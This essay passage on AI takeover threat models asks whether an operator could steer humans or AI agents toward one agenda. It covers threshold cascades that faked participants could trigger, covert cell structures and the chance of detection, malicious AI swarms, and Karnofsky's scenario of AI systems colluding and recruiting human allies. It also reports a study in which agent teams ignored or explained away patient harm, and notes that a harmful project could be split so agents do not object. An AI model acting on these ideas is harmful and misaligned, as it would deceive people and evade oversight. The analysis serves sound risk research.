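The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

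Now suppose the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join just one rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would report a riot in one and a lone vandal in the other. Granovetter argued that we can't infer what people in a crowd want from what the crowd does.

In general, if *F*(*r*) is the number of people whose threshold is *r* or less, the riot grows until:

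*F*(*r*) = *r*

The sudden change doesn't depend on the neat sequence of thresholds. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. The riot stops at about six people if the standard deviation is just under 12.2, but nearly everyone joins if it is just over that.

An AI operator could exploit this by faking participants. In the second crowd, one convincing fake rioter would make it look like two people were rioting. Both people with a threshold of 2 would then join, and the riot would spread to all 100. The operator would have changed only people's beliefs about how many others had started, not their views on rioting.

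In practice the operator would not know anyone's threshold, and people may not know their own. Most people watch their friends more closely than a crowd. The same sensitivity helps defenders, since persuading one person to wait can stop the whole process. The model applies only when people can see one another act, so compliers who carry out secret tasks alone would not set off such a chain.

### The 3.5% finding

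Research on protest movements seems to suggest how many compliers an operator would need to bring down a government. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to remove a government or win independence for a territory. Chenoweth later found that no campaign had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak.

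In the United States, 3.5% is about 12 million people. If an AI contacted every American and one in 10,000 complied, it would recruit 34,000 people, or about one for every 350 it needed. More people would comply with a request to attend a march than with a request to commit a crime, but most calls to protest still fall far short of 3.5%.

In 2020 Chenoweth cautioned that the 3.5% figure was a rule of thumb, not a law. At least two campaigns had failed despite passing it, one in Brunei in 1962 and one in Bahrain after 2011, and many others had succeeded with fewer people. Chenoweth also pointed out that the organisers of past campaigns were not aiming for 3.5%. A movement that chases the number without building wider support may not get the same result.

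Even a reliable threshold for open protest would be a poor guide to how many people a covert plan would need. Large protests work partly because soldiers and officials see their neighbours in the street and start to doubt that the government will last, so some stop obeying it. A cause that can bring out 3.5% of the population also usually has many more supporters at home. People who comply in secret don't show officials that the government is losing support, and if they don't know the plan's real purpose, they may abandon it when they find out. But a plan that relies on sabotage or on people with access to important systems might need far fewer than 3.5%.

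### Strangers recruited for sabotage

Russian and Iranian intelligence services provide the closest human precedent for directing scattered compliers from a distance. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that Russia lost many of its agents in Europe to expulsions after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia has since relied heavily on people it recruits online, many of whom do one job for money.

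One of the main counts, kept by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague and the think tank GLOBSEC, lists 151 incidents linked to Russia between 2022 and early 2026 and 172 identified perpetrators, according to Notes from Poland (2026). About 95% of the perpetrators were one-time agents with no formal ties to Russian intelligence, according to Odessa Journal's account of a Ukrainian government summary. That would be about 163 people in four years.

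The true number is probably higher. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) added 41 incidents to the earlier list, 29 of which happened before the middle of 2025 but took investigators longer to find or attribute. German agencies alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, according to The Moscow Times (2026), though some may have had nothing to do with Russia. Arrests are also incomplete. Associated Press' *Western officials say Russia is behind a campaign of sabotage across Europe* found charges or convictions in about a quarter of the cases in its database.

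The attacks have become more serious. In a November 2026 paper, summarised in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026), the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) counted 14 arson attacks in the year to September, up from seven. Incidents with explosives rose from four to 11. The IISS describes most of those involved as unskilled recruits, often criminals or vulnerable people, some of whom don't know what is in the packages they carry.

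But Russia has not got what it wanted. The IISS found that the sabotage had neither significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine nor led European governments to abandon it. Those governments instead raised defence spending by about 12% in 2024 and again in 2025, although the war itself is a much more likely reason than the sabotage.

The campaign has still burdened Europe beyond the physical damage. In November 2025, explosives went off under a freight train in eastern Poland, and a passenger train with almost 500 people had to stop on the same line. Nobody was hurt, but Poland sent 10,000 troops to guard infrastructure, according to Associated Press' *Russia is trying to overwhelm Europe with its sabotage campaign*. *Acts of sabotage linked to Russia surge in Europe* (Redstall, 2025) reports that European intelligence services now spend as much time on Russian interference as on terrorism.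 A few compliers can therefore occupy many defenders, which is useful to an operator but falls far short of control.

Iran's results in Israel look similar. Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, reported 13 serious cases of spying for Iran in 2024, and prosecutors charged 27 Israelis in them. That is about one in 370,000 Israelis, though it leaves out anyone the service did not catch. The charges ranged from vandalism and photographing sites to plots to kill officials and scientists. Shin Bet said it had stopped the plots. In the most serious case, the authorities accused seven people of carrying out about 600 tasks over two years, including photographing air bases. But the seven were an organised ring, so their case is weak evidence of what an operator could do with strangers recruited one at a time.

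### Whether more handlers would have helped

Directing people takes human labour, just as conversation does. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia. By Night, He Recruited Saboteurs* reports that one recruiter found at least a dozen agents in four EU countries in 2024. At a dozen agents each, it would take more than 800 recruiters to find 10,000 agents in a year. An AI could run as many of these conversations at once as its computing power allowed, and it could keep track of every recruit.

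If handlers were the limiting factor, Russia would probably want more recruits of the same kind. Instead, Poland's internal security service reports that Russia is moving from individual recruits to "professional" networks, according to the Associated Press (2026). This supports the objection that strangers are unreliable. A person who does one job for cash may take the money and do nothing, do the job badly or get caught, and better instructions can't fix all of that. But the shift is only partial. Six months later, the IISS still found that unskilled recruits were by far the largest group.

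Networks are more reliable than lone recruits but easier to expose as a whole, because a recruit who knows nobody else can't give anyone away. On 4 December 2026, Ukraine announced that it had dismantled a Russian sabotage network planning attacks in Europe and had identified at least 42 suspects, according to *Ucrânia anuncia desmantelamento de rede de sabotagem russa que atuava na Europa* (Sofia, 2026). In October, Turkey detained 85 members of a gang linked to an arson attack on a satellite internet station in Poland, according to The Insider.

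An AI could try to get the benefits of both by running a network whose members know only the AI. That would protect the members from one another, but every line of communication would lead back to the same operator. Suppose a plan has 100 cells, the police have a 10% chance of uncovering each one in a year, and any uncovered cell leads them to the operator. The operator's chance of staying hidden for the year is then 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If the 100 cells were rival gangs, the police would uncover about ten and the other 90 would carry on. If only one uncovered cell in 20 led to the operator, the chance of staying hidden would rise to about 61%, but with 1,000 cells it would fall below 1%.

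Identifying the operator doesn't necessarily stop the plan. European governments know that Russia is behind the sabotage, but they can't arrest its intelligence chiefs. A state can survive exposure because it has territory and an army, but a criminal, or an AI without a protector, would have to stay hidden much longer.

### The forecast of AI swarms

AI agents are easier to put under one agenda than people are, because an operator can copy them and give each the same instructions. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues predict that propagandists will take advantage of this. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

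Some of what the article describes has already happened. Deepfakes appeared in 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few humans visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect the text and train their models on it. In laboratory experiments, language models have also changed people's deep-seated beliefs. But none of these is a swarm with all five features.

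The rest is projection. Schroeder and colleagues think one adversary could run thousands of false personas that join different communities and make a fringe opinion look like the majority view. The personas could run huge numbers of small experiments on their messages and harass critics until they withdrew from public life. In the most extreme case, they could undermine trust in courts and electoral commissions until people accepted "emergency" measures such as postponing an election. The researchers call these harms "conditional claims" and say much depends on how platforms and governments respond.

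Schroeder and colleagues attribute the weak results of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign partly to the cost and slow pace of human operators. This repeats the labour argument, and readers' limited attention is still an obstacle. The new idea is the false crowd, which could fake the majority opinion of a community in a way that a single account can't. People who ignore a stranger's argument may still care what most of their community thinks, so a false crowd could work like the fake rioter in Granovetter's square. However, it can't have any effect unless an audience notices it, and the batches of AI-written comments that Iranian operators produced in 2026 drew little reaction.

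Accounts working towards one goal also leave traces. Platforms look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. Swarms could evade older detectors by varying their tone and posting times, but the more closely the accounts work together, the more traces they leave. Schroeder and colleagues expect an arms race in which defenders' realistic aim is to make swarms more expensive and easier to discover.

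A swarm is mainly a way to put fake people under one agenda. It may change what real people believe or how many of them turn up somewhere, but it can't occupy a ministry or unload a truck. To do those things, the operator still has to direct real people, who have their own reasons for turning up or staying home.

### When every agent leaves the checking to another

AI agents do not always work well together either. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model, using five versions of Claude. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between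 safety and cost.

Each team had one manager and eight programmers. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The teams' programs therefore missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 test patients with sepsis. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

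Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and more likely to ignore a problem or explain it away. Averaged over the models, single agents led by 24 points, but by 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked much less well for the news task.

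The experiment measured safety lapses, not failures to reach the team's goal, so it doesn't show that a coordinated AI campaign is likely to fail if nobody checks the whole plan. The team's goal conflicted with safety, because a program that missed more patients generally saved more money. The researchers build on an earlier study titled *AI organizations are more effective but less aligned than individual agents*.

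The result may even help a malicious operator. If an agent that sees only its own part of a task is less likely to object to the harm done by the whole, an operator could avoid objections by splitting up a harmful project, much as a person might deliver a parcel without objecting because they don't know what is in it. The researchers' third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, included requests to evade sanctions and manipulate feelings about an election. Teams of one older model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, though the gap was smaller for most newer models.

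The lapses were also fairly easy to fix. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write a safety document brought the teams close to the level of single agents in most cases, but group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. An operator could presumably put one agent in charge of secrecy, or of checking that the parts of a plan fit together, in the same way. The study therefore suggests that coordination among AI agents takes deliberate design, but not that it is especially difficult.

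### Rival agendas

A common agenda also requires one operator, or several with the same goal, to direct most of the compliers. If many companies, governments and criminals have similar AI systems, they will approach the same people for different purposes. Suppose ten equally persuasive operators divide the 1,000 willing people from the earlier example. Each gets about 100, and the chance that a given operator finds all three skills it needs falls from over 99.9% to about 25%. Rivals can also expose one another's plans, as governments and AI companies already do.

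In Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers the objection that such a balance of power would stop any one side from winning. He thinks this objection is reasonable for many stories about new military technology, but not if the AI systems have different goals from humans and are willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with humans. The AI systems could recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises of better treatment later, and use those allies to rent property and servers that nobody else could shut down.

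But Karnofsky only assumes this cooperation for the sake of argument. AI systems from competing developers might have goals as different from one another's as from ours, and each would have to trust the others not to reveal the plan. Copies of a single model are more worrying. Ten competing firms could all run their outreach on the same model, and if that model had a hidden goal of its own, all ten firms' outreach would serve that goal.

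Rivalry between humans is a more dependable obstacle, but it may favor malicious operators. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones, because platforms often reward outrage and fear, and honest operators would not impersonate or deceive people. Defenders have other advantages, such as police powers and control of the platforms, but they must use these before an operator's compliers act.
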